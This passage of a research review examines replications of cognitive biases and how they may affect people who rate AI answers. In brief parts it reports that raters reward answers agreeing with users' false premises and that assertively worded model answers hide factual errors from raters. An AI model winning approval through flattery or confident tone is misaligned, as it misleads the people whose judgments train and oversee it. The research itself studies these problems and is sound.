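Raters can also meet a claim several times in one task, for instance when they rank several answers to the same question or when an answer restates its main point at the end. This is more worrying when the user's question contains a falsehood. The rater reads it in the question, perhaps without evaluating it, and again moments later in an answer that agrees with the user. This repetition might be one reason why raters reward the agreeable answers that Shapira and colleagues studied. The delay between the two readings is short, and the registered report found the largest effect at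 short delays. But none of the studies described here tested this hypothesis.

The closest evidence on professional raters comes from people who review social media posts. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, at TaskUs, a company that moderates content for technology firms. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. This gap is much smaller than in the trivia data and fits the meta-analysis's lower figure for headlines, but repetition still made these professionals more likely to rate a headline as true.

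In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated headlines for accuracy instead of interest at the start. For them, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. Estimates of how much this helped range from almost nothing to more than enough to cancel the effect of repetition. But Lin and colleagues found the same protection in larger samples of the general public in India (997 people) and the Philippines (1,184 people).

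AI companies generally tell raters to consider accuracy from the start, so raters should get much of this protection while they work. It may wear off between shifts, since Ye and colleagues estimate that it lasts about two days. The protection also depends on the question the rater is trying to answer. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier studies of headlines, in which repetition had a larger effect after people rated how funny the headlines were than after they rated how willing they were to share them. One possible reason is that people think about truth when deciding what to share but not when deciding what is funny. A rater who judges whether each answer is correct is therefore probably better protected than one who only picks the answer they prefer.

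## The dispute over ease of recall

The availability heuristic, unlike the truth effect, concerns what people recall for themselves. Tversky and Kahneman's idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind could describe two processes. Someone wondering whether chatbots often invent references might remember five cases and conclude that they do, judging by what they recalled. Or they might notice that the cases came to mind easily and conclude that there must be many more, judging by how easy recall felt. There is good evidence that people do the first, but the best-known evidence for the second has not replicated in large samples.

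The early experiments couldn't separate how easy recall felt from how much people recalled. In one, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women and said it contained more men. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, point out that people could also recall about 50% more of the famous names than the less famous ones. Anyone who counted the names they remembered would have found that about 60% were men and given the wrong answer without relying on how easy recall felt.

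### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz and colleagues designed an experiment in which the two processes should lead to opposite answers. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. Most people in a pretest could easily think of eight or nine but struggled to get past ten. The women then rated themselves on assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety, supposedly to show whether they would be interested in relaxation training.

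Recalling twelve examples of their own assertiveness should make people feel more assertive than recalling six if they judge by what they recall. It should make them feel less assertive if they judge by how easily the examples come to mind, since a woman who struggles to find a twelfth example may decide that she can't be very assertive.

| Examples requested | Self-rating after assertive examples (1 to 10) | Self-rating after unassertive examples (1 to 10) |
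|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The averages almost perfectly fit the idea that people judged by how easy recall felt, but each comes from only nine or ten women, and the crossover was not statistically significant (p < 0.07). A second experiment, with 158 students, found the same pattern, and there it was significant. Another possible explanation was that people asked for twelve examples padded their lists with weak ones. To check this, two judges rated the last two examples from some of the second experiment's lists, and those on the longer lists were, if anything, stronger.

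In the third experiment, 78 women did the task while listening to meditation music. Some were told that the music helped people remember the kind of occasion they had to describe, and others that it helped with the opposite kind. When the women could attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music, the pattern reversed. This is the cleverest evidence for felt ease, because it changes what the feeling means without changing the task. But these women didn't find twelve examples significantly harder than six, so it is odd that the feeling had so much influence. In the second experiment, telling students how hard others had found the task was also meant to change what the feeling meant, but it made no significant difference.

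The finding became famous anyway. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, Kahneman presented it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as an example of rigorous research and was impressed that psychologists knew how to reverse the effect.

### An effect that survived correction

Hundreds of experiments have since asked people for a few examples or for many. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) combined 263 studies from 142 papers. The average effect was r = 0.253, or about d = 0.52, where researchers expected the standard effect and asked about the same thing people had just recalled.

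The meta-analysis also found publication bias. Two corrections reduced the average effect to 0.159 and 0.193, or roughly d = 0.3 to 0.4, with both confidence intervals well above zero. After correction, the effect was no longer reliable when the judgment was only indirectly related to the examples, as when people listed good or bad things about New York and then said how far away it felt.

Even if the meta-analysis is taken at face value, felt ease explains only part of the effect. In the studies where people rated how easy the task had been, Weingarten and Hutchinson found that reported ease accounted for about half of the effect (0.114), leaving 0.105 unexplained. The remainder can't come from people counting their examples, since that would push ratings the other way. One proposal is that people trying to think of a twelfth assertive act also remember times when they backed down. If so,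 part of the "ease" effect comes from what people recall.

### Large direct tests

Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven well-known findings on representative samples of American adults. Six replicated, though the effects were mostly smaller than in earlier studies of students. The seventh, the crossover in ease of retrieval, did not. According to Replication Index, the sample was 1,325 people and the result was F = 1.31, p = 0.25.

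In *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) ran three studies of 312 to 350 people each. They varied how many reasons witnesses gave for identifying someone, or how many examples witnesses gave of having a strong or weak memory. Neither number affected the witnesses' confidence. They then repeated the original assertiveness experiment with 661 people and again found no effect. In three of the four studies, people found the longer list harder, as intended, so a failure to create the feeling of difficulty can't explain most of these results.

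The samples were also large enough. If the true effect were the corrected r = 0.193, a study of 661 people would detect it more than 99% of the time. The reported test statistics imply effects of only about r = 0.03 in the national sample and 0.05 in the replication by Groncki and colleagues. Even if both effects were in the predicted direction, the upper limits of their 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.09 and 0.12, both below 0.193.

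By comparison, one of the small successful experiments that Replication Index lists, by Yahalom and Schul (2016), had 20 participants and found an effect of d = 1.15. With ten people in each group, an effect below about d = 0.94 would not have been significant.

### Schimmack's reanalysis

The meta-analysis already included large, then unpublished studies by Yeager and Krosnick. They hardly changed the average because the method gives a very large study only slightly more weight than a mid-sized one. When Weingarten and Hutchinson weighted strictly by precision instead, the average fell from 0.253 to 0.144.

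Ulrich Schimmack argued on Replication Index that the corrected estimates were also too high. His argument depends on how the correction works. Like the correction that Ye and colleagues used for repetition, it fits a line to the effects plotted against their standard errors and takes the value where the standard error is zero. Their version, PEESE, assumes that the exaggeration grows with the square of the standard error, while another version, PET, assumes that it grows with the standard error itself. By convention, researchers report the PEESE estimate if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero, and the PET estimate otherwise.

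Schimmack first reproduced the published results closely with an analysis that weighted every data point equally. He then found that seven points, each based on fewer than ten people, strongly influenced the line. The standard error is 1/√(N − 3), which is 0.45 for a group of 8 people and 0.10 for a group of 103. The smallest groups are therefore far out on the graph, where they can change the line's slope.

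Weighting each point by its sample size then lowered the PET estimate to 0.006. This doesn't settle the matter, because the regression line now depends heavily on a few very large samples, as Schimmack acknowledges.

Six of the seven tiny groups came from one unpublished dissertation, which split 198 children by age and topic into groups of seven to nine. It was one study with a null result, but it entered the meta-analysis as six. Extra null results from tiny groups make small studies look less biased than they are, which flattens the line and raises the estimate at zero. Schimmack then built a new dataset from published papers, including some from after 2014, and took only the main test of the effect from each study.

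| Data and weighting | PET estimate (95% interval) | PEESE estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, as published | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Same data, weighted by sample size | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.05) | – |
| One test per published study, unweighted | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.22) |
| One test per published study, weighted | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.02) | – |

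In the right-hand column, the estimate depends heavily on the choice between PET and PEESE. With one test per study, PEESE still gives 0.18, almost the same as the published figure. Schimmack sets it aside because PET no longer differs from zero, which is the conventional reason for doing so, and because the PEESE curve overestimates the effects in large samples.

But PET tends to underestimate real effects. If journals published only results that just reached significance, every published effect would be about twice its standard error. The line would then run to zero whether the true effect was zero or too small for those studies to detect. An estimate near zero therefore shows that the published studies are poor evidence for the effect, but the effect may still exist.

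The published results do look heavily selected. In the new dataset, 83% of them were significant, but Schimmack's model of how their strength is distributed implies that only 8% would have been if researchers had reported every test.

This is a blog analysis by a committed critic who doubted the effect before starting and who decided which test in each paper was the main one. His verdict that ease of retrieval is "a theory without credible evidence" is stronger than some of his own findings support. He identifies a few sets of experiments with stronger results, in which people judged how expensive a shop was, how well they remembered an event, or what they would pay for a trip to England. He suggests that people may rely on how easy recall feels when they have no settled opinion, whereas most people already have a firm view of how assertive they are. This is a guess, but it matters for raters,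 who often have no settled opinion about the answer they are judging.

The reanalysis alone wouldn't be enough to reject the meta-analysis. But the large direct tests support the reanalysis, and they are better evidence because they don't need correcting for publication bias.

### Brands and headlines

Two newer projects tested judgments other than those about personality. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025) showed people invented brands alongside pleasant and unpleasant words, then asked them to recall either one or several of the words before rating the brand. Across two preregistered experiments with 392 people in all, recalling several words felt much harder than recalling one (d = 1.00 and 1.61), but it didn't change the ratings in the way expected if people relied on how easy recall felt.

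In the first experiment, recalling even one word felt hard, so the experiment compared difficult recall with very difficult recall. The second experiment had a clearer contrast, and its effect was even closer to zero. Ingendahl and colleagues also suggest that people may infer less from difficulty when they know there are only a few words to remember.

People who said the task was easy did show stronger effects of the words on their ratings. This fits the view that felt ease matters, but those people may simply have paid more attention or remembered more. In the second experiment, the link between reported ease and the size of the effect was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for memory.

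*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) comes closer to what raters do, because people judged a text. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 128 people read six ambiguous headlines, three real and three fake, and wrote two or six reasons why each might be true, or why it might be false. The number of reasons made no significant difference to how credible the headlines seemed. The second experiment, with 135 people, added a time limit, which didn't produce an effect either.

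These experiments could easily have missed a small effect. People also found it fairly hard to produce even two reasons, with a median difficulty of 6.8 out of 9, compared with 8.0 for six. An earlier study by Ask and colleagues found that ease affected credibility, using a similar task but a single videotaped speaker.

### What raters recall

In both projects, the content people produced strongly affected their ratings. Those who wrote reasons for believing the headlines rated them 4.9 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.7 for those who wrote reasons against. In the first brand experiment, each brand had appeared with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant words, yet people rated a brand about 1.1 points higher out of 7 when they had to recall the pleasant ones. Some participants may have felt their ratings should match what they had just written, so the true effects are probably smaller.

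Critics of the availability heuristic have called this half of it trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind. But it still explains some mistakes. A rater may accept the orbit story because they remember that it is warmer nearer a fire and can't think of anything against it. They can make this mistake without noticing how quickly the fire came to mind, and the remedy is to give them the fact they're missing, such as that Australia has summer in January.

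Doubts about felt ease affect some explanations of rater error more than others. Irving and Askell, like Google DeepMind's safety paper, rely on the general idea that people take shortcuts, so the doubts hardly affect them. The doubts matter more for Zhang and colleagues, who use availability to help explain why raters like conventional text, even though a rater reading an answer isn't recalling examples of anything. If their argument is that conventional text feels good because it comes to mind easily, it relies on the disputed claim about felt ease.

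Even if the effect of listing six or twelve examples had been solid, companies might not have learned much from it about their raters. Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* points out that people usually judge personality or frequency within a few seconds, without listing any examples.

Asking raters to write down what might be wrong with an answer would probably change their scores, but might not make them more accurate. In the headline experiment, people who wrote down reasons a headline might be false believed both real and fake headlines less, and got no better at telling them apart. A company that asked raters for the flaws in only one of two answers could bias the comparison.

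## Replications of anchoring, representativeness and credibility cues

Of the three shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, anchoring and representativeness have replicated better than availability, at least the version of availability that depends on how easy recall feels. Psychologists know less about the cues that most resemble features of AI answers, such as a friendly manner, a confident tone or an expert source, because few researchers have closely repeated the original experiments.

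For several of these findings, the basic effect replicates, but claims about what weakens it or who is immune to it do not. Those claims would be the most useful to an AI company, because they would help it choose raters and write instructions for them.

### Anchoring

People first asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles give larger estimates of its length than people first asked to compare it with 70 miles. *What have I just done?*, which uses this example, points out that people know the first number is wrong and unlikely to help, yet it still affects their answers. A rater who sees that a colleague gave an answer 8 out of 10 might make the same mistake.

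Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in the study of judgment. Sobkow, Surowski and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual replication study of fifteen JDM effects*, describe Many Labs 1, an early test in which 36 labs tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people. Ten clearly replicated, including anchoring.

Claims about how to reduce anchoring have replicated much less well. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich distinguished between starting numbers that people think of themselves and numbers they are given. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from the freezing point of water, which they know is too high, and work down. Someone asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920 starts from a year the experimenter chose. In 2005 Epley and Gilovich reported that warning people about anchoring made them move further from their own starting numbers,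 but not from numbers the experimenter supplied.

According to Norris (2019), that experiment had only 48 participants. If half of them received the warning, the difference between the groups had to reach about d = 0.58 to be significant, so the study could hardly have detected a modest benefit without overestimating it.

Epley and Gilovich also reported that people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, were less susceptible to anchoring. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) retested both claims, along with the claim that a distracting mental task makes anchoring worse, and found that none of the three factors changed the strength of the effect. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* labels this replication "mixed" because anchoring itself was robust. It also lists a 2021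 replication by Kroworsch and colleagues, who found evidence against the claim that a warning helps people move away from their own starting numbers.

Other personality traits don't predict who resists anchoring either. In meta-analyses, the average effect of many of these traits is roughly zero. This may be partly a measurement problem, because an analysis of more than 50,000 estimates found that measures of how easily a particular person is anchored are unreliable. A company would therefore struggle to screen out raters who are prone to anchoring.

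### Why the theories of anchoring are less secure

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the number and adjust too little. If so, people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the number. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it. They recommend discarding the current version of the theory, though they still think some theory of adjustment is the most promising approach.

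The main rival theory holds that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone who wonders whether the Mississippi is 2,000 miles long may think of how many states it passes through, which raises their estimate. But in 2019 Adam Harris and colleagues published several failed replications of a key result behind this theory. A third explanation is that a large number changes how people use the scale. After they think about 2,000 miles, 500 miles seems short, so they choose a bigger figure for the same river.

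All three theories predict that people who consider 2,000 miles will give larger estimates than people who consider 70, so repeating that experiment can't show which theory is right. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to find out what makes anchoring stronger or weaker, which takes far more data.

Suppose anchoring shifts estimates by d standard deviations. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the measured shift is about √(2/n). Testing whether a warning halves the shift takes four groups, because researchers have to measure the shift both with and without the warning. The difference between the two shifts would be d/2, with a standard error of about √(4/n). To have the same chance of detecting it, researchers need eight times as many people in each group and twice as many groups, or 16 times as many people in total.

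The uncertainty about theory matters because predicting whether anchoring should carry over to a new task requires a theory. In two of Röseler and colleagues' four studies, people gave their estimates on a visual scale or by choosing between two options, and anchoring disappeared. Many raters also choose between two options. The researchers changed the format to allow faster responses, not to compare formats, so this is only a hint that pairwise choices might be less vulnerable than numerical scores. Anchoring also seems to require that people notice the number, since two large preregistered replications found no effect of numbers flashed too quickly to see consciously.

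### Linda and James

The Linda problem, in which people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, has faced a tougher test than most findings. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the apparent mistake came from the wording. "Bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone who is either one, just as "friends and colleagues" on a guest list includes friends who are not colleagues. Hertwig also expected people to do better when estimating how many people fit a description than when judging a probability.

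Hertwig and Kahneman tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in 2001. They asked some participants how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or were bank tellers and feminists. Other participants estimated how many "are bank tellers and are feminists", a phrase that is harder to misread. They also asked about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, with Republicans as the unlikely group and Republicans and artists as the combined group.

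Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated this with 1,032 people recruited online in the United States. Each person estimated only one group for each character. On average, people thought that 9.9 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers but that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. The effect was d = 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.67), close to the average of 0.59 in the three original experiments. The clearer wording gave almost the same estimate, 19.6, so ambiguity about "and" doesn't explain the result.

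No participant in this experiment contradicted themselves, because each estimated only one group. But the average estimate was lower for the larger group than for the smaller one, which can't be right.

The James problem probably failed to replicate. The original effect was d = 0.62, but it came from three experiments with very different results. Estimates for Republicans and artists exceeded those for Republicans by 4, 10 and 23 points. In the replication, the estimate for Republicans and artists was lower than the one for Republicans, 15.2 against 18.4 (d = −0.17, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.00).

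One possible reason is that James's description fits an artist less well than Linda's fits a feminist. People estimated that 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 in 100 people like James were artists, so adding "artists" may have done less to make the group resemble James. Chandrashekar and colleagues also left out some extra questions that might have encouraged people to compare the groups. That is unlikely to explain the failure, because the original experiment that found the 23-point gap seems to have left them out too.

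The replication used only two character descriptions, so it supports the claim that resemblance can badly mislead people but gives little idea of how often it does. A rater who trusts an answer because it reads like an expert's work is plausibly relying on representativeness, but we can't estimate the size of this effect from the Linda problem.

### Ignoring how common something is

Other work on representativeness has also held up. In a preregistered experiment, 623 people attempted nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper on the subject, and the original results replicated for eight of them. The problems test whether people judge by resemblance and neglect statistical information such as sample size.

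The evidence on prediction is less settled. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, reported that people with and without statistical training predict outcomes by resemblance, with little regard for how common each outcome is or how accurate the evidence is. In their best-known example, people read a personality sketch and judged whether it described an engineer or a lawyer. Some learned that the sketch came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, but this made little difference to their answers.

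Switching the pools should have made a large difference. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person is an engineer equal the odds in the pool multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Changing the pool's odds from 30/70 to 70/30 therefore raises the final odds by a factor of about 5.4. If people with the first pool think there is a 50% chance that the sketch describes an engineer, people with the second should say about 84%.

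Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, planned to repeat seven studies from the 1973 version of this work with 1,309 Americans. Their report contained simulated data as a placeholder, and no results seem to have appeared since. Later experiments by other researchers complicate the original claim by suggesting that people use information about the pool routinely and without effort, and that their apparent neglect of it comes from mixing two strategies, one based mainly on the pool and the other mainly on the sketch.

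For a rater, the equivalent of the pool is how often the chatbot gets this kind of question wrong. A polished answer about the seasons deserves less trust if the chatbot's polished answers about astronomy are often wrong. But raters rarely know the error rate, which may be why they ignore it, so telling them would be a sensible first remedy.

### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a good or bad overall impression of someone changes how people judge that person's separate qualities. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent and was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Of the 118 undergraduates who watched, those who saw the warm version found the instructor's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, whereas those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

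A chatbot's friendly tone could have a similar effect, leading a rater to score an answer higher for correctness as well as for manner. But the instructor's mannerisms may really have been more pleasant in the warm interview, so the ratings of accent and appearance are better evidence of the effect. The experiment also used only one instructor so, as with the food additives, adding more participants wouldn't show whether the result holds for other instructors.

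No preregistered direct replication of this experiment seems to exist, but related experiments have found similar results. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who expected a lecturer to be warm judged the lecturer a more effective teacher than did students who expected a cold one. This design avoids the problem of changed mannerisms because only the advance description differed.

An experiment described in Simply Psychology's *Halo Effect In Psychology* is closer to rating text. Sixty men read an essay, half of them a well-written version and half a poor one, and they rated its writer more favourably when she was attractive. Her looks most influenced how they judged the writing when the essay was poor. If that pattern holds more widely, a halo would distort ratings most when raters most need to notice faults. But the experiment had few readers and several conditions, and detailed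 findings from such studies often fail to replicate.

### Confident advisers

The confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right, is the usual psychological explanation for why a chatbot might gain approval by sounding sure of itself. Price and Stone (2004) studied it by testing how people chose between financial advisers. According to Wake Forest University's account of the research (2001), fictional advisers estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise, and two-thirds of the students said they would hire the overconfident adviser.

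The students' choice is a mistake if they want accurate probabilities. Suppose that two advisers each pick the right direction for 70% of stocks, but the cautious one always claims to be 70% sure and the overconfident one 95%. A standard way to score such forecasts is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. The cautious adviser scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the overconfident one scores about 0.27. Price and Stone suggest that people assume the confident adviser knows more and gets the direction right more often.

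In everyday life, confidence is often a good sign of knowledge. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) paired people who would both earn money if they agreed on the right answer, and gave only one of them good information. In an experiment on identifying faces, they confirmed that people with better information were more confident and that their confidence made them persuasive. The partners had no reason to mislead each other, so trusting the confident one helped both. If a chatbot learned to sound confident because raters liked it, its confidence would no longer be a good sign of knowledge.

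The best estimate of how much confidence persuades comes from the replication of a different claim. In 2010 Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala reported that non-experts are more persuasive when they sound certain, and experts when they sound uncertain. A registered report repeated one of their experiments, on restaurant recommendations, with 1,018 people. Certainty made experts more persuasive (d = 0.28, interval 0.03 to 0.52), while the effect for non-experts was 0.10 and not significant. The claim about experts therefore did not replicate, and the results fitted the simpler idea that confidence persuades. But the effects were modest, and the replication doesn't directly test the choice between financial advisers.

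Confidence seems to matter less when people can see who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, confident advisers who proved wrong received low credibility ratings. When information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, people relied on confidence. They were also less likely to check confident advice, so its errors can go uncorrected.

People who rate AI answers are often in that position, because checking an answer takes time and nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right. Paying them for time spent checking, or showing them the correct answers to some past tasks, would address the cause more directly than warning them about confident language.

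Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This would be useful for recruiting raters, but it is a new claim about which people resist a bias, and similar claims about anchoring and hard-to-read fonts have not held up in larger samples. A company should want to see the finding replicated before using it to choose raters.

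### Argument quality and length

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion that is meant to predict when people will rely on such cues. Its developers, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, proposed that people who are willing and able to think about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, and that other people rely more on cues such as the number of arguments or who is making them.

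The theory is the usual source for the idea that people treat longer arguments as stronger. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new exam. Nine arguments persuaded students more than three, even when the arguments were weak, if the exam wouldn't affect them, but students it would affect were more persuaded by additional arguments only if the arguments were good. The large replication projects that tested this theory examined argument quality, not the number of arguments, so they didn't test the claim about length.

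A related prediction is that argument quality matters more to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported this effect in 1983, and Many Labs 3 later repeated the test with 2,365 people. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, participants in the repeat found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but those with a high need for cognition did not respond reliably more to the difference.

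Argument quality had a smaller effect than one might hope, about d = 0.37 when converted from the reported figure. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the strong arguments would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the weak ones about 60% of the time. A starker contrast between the arguments would presumably have produced a larger effect.

Petty and Cacioppo objected that Many Labs 3 had departed from the original method in ways that could have hidden the difference between people. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested this objection by comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with an improved one, and found the predicted pattern only with the improved procedure.

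Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. With the improved procedure, people who liked thinking responded more to argument quality, which gives Petty and Cacioppo's prediction some support. But the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found, and it explained only about 2% of the variation in responses that the rest of the model left unexplained. Ebersole and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the improved procedure worked better than the old one (p = 0.135).

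The prediction is probably true, even though Many Labs 3 originally failed to support it. However, later evidence did not support the complaint that the procedure caused that failure. Because the effect is so small, a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking would give a company choosing raters very little information about who will see through a weak answer.

### Expert status and popularity

Research on expert sources began well before the elaboration likelihood model. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported that a credible source persuaded people more than an untrustworthy one, although people learned the same amount from both. More recent experiments vary the source of a social media post or its number of likes, and ask readers how credible the post is.

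A meta-analysis from June 2026 combined 18 of these experiments, with 14,188 people. On average, adding a credibility cue raised perceived credibility by g = 0.31 (interval 0.22 to 0.40).

| Type of cue or participant | Effect on perceived credibility (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the source is, such as an expert or official body | 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 11 |
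| How other users responded, such as likes and shares | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.27 | 8 |
| Students, either type of cue | 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.61 | 10 |
| Other people, either type of cue | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 9 |

The figure for non-students is probably the better guide to professional raters. The effects also varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between zero and 0.6.

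These averages may be too high. The meta-analysis found no significant sign of publication bias, but such tests often miss it with only 19 effects. More than half of the papers rejected after a full reading lacked the numbers needed to calculate an effect. The effects found also shrank by about 0.2 per decade. The researchers suggest that users have become warier, but better methods could produce the same trend.

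Believing an expert more than a stranger is usually sensible. These experiments measured how credible a post seemed, not whether readers judged it correctly. Citing an expert misleads a rater only if the citation is false or irrelevant, as when an answer credits the orbit story to an astronomer who never said it. A rater with the time and means can check such a claim.

### The results side by side

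A dash means there is no comparable figure. Findings without a direct replication have not failed to replicate, and most have some support from related experiments.

| Finding | Original effect | Effect in replication or later research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number people have just considered shifts their estimates | – | Found across 36 labs | Replicated |
| Warnings or a liking for thought reduce anchoring | Warning helped in a study of 48 people | No reliable reduction | Failed |
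| Having less time to adjust increases anchoring | – | Not found in four studies, 898 people | Not supported |
| Linda: the combined group seems larger | d = 0.59 | d = 0.49 | Replicated |
| James: the combined group seems larger | d = 0.62 | d = −0.17 | Probably failed |
| People judge by resemblance in the 1972 problems | Nine problems | Eight of nine | Mostly replicated |
| People predict by resemblance and neglect how common outcomes are | – | No results from the planned replication | Open |
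| Warmth improves ratings of unrelated traits | Found with 118 students | – | No good direct replication |
| People prefer confident advisers | Two-thirds chose the overconfident one | d = 0.10 and 0.28 in a related test | Some support, no direct replication |
| Experts persuade better when uncertain | Reported in 2010 | Certainty helped experts, d = 0.28 | Failed |
| Strong arguments persuade more than weak ones | – | d = 0.37 | Replicated |
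| Argument quality matters more to people who like thinking | – | Not reliable in Many Labs 3, very small in 2017 | Disputed |
| More arguments persuade people who have little at stake | Nine arguments beat three | Not tested in Many Labs 3 | Open |
| Expert or official sources seem more credible | – | g = 0.41 across 11 effects | Supported by a meta-analysis |

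## Experiments and records of people judging AI answers

People who rate AI answers seem to miss more factual errors when an answer is worded confidently, and they tend to prefer longer answers, up to a point. This evidence comes from people judging machine-written text, so it doesn't depend on whether results about fonts, food additives or the Linda problem carry over to raters. But hardly any of these experiments measured how easy the answers felt to read, so they show that raters make mistakes but usually don't explain why.

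### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added a hidden instruction to most of the requests. One instruction was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another was to be cautious and uncertain. A third was to use simple words, as if writing for a child, and a fourth was to use long words and technical terms.

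Hosking and colleagues had 1,500 answers to test. Native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, marked the answers for seven kinds of error, including factual mistakes. The study collected 7,200 annotations from far fewer raters, because one person could take part up to 200 times.

The hidden instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the three researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

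| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones. For every 100 errors the researchers found, raters reported about 57 in the cautious answers and 9 in the assertive ones. These ratios are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction (24.6% is about 14 answers) and were checking answers from their own experiment.

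Tone may not explain the whole difference. Answers written to sound knowledgeable may contain invented specific details, which are harder to check than vague statements. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner experiment would keep every claim the same and change only the confidence of the wording.

The raters also had very little time. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and the typical rater made over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. People who don't have time to look anything up will go by something else, such as tone, which they can judge without any research.

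Comparing the simple and technical answers is the closest this experiment comes to testing fluency. If easy text seems truer, raters should have reported fewer errors in the simple answers, but they reported about the same number in both. The test is weak because nobody asked the raters how easy the answers were to read, and because technical language may make a writer seem expert, which would lead raters to report fewer errors in the technical answers.

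In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer that the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though the swap doesn't make an answer false. This looks like the halo effect. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first and that it affects everything else they mark.

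A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When people went through the list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores matched the errors more closely. So the wording of the task can change what a score measures, and a checklist takes little effort to add.

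All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to current ones. The findings about raters' behaviour may still hold, but nobody seems to have repeated the assertiveness experiment with new raters and newer models.

### Bad grammar and bad facts

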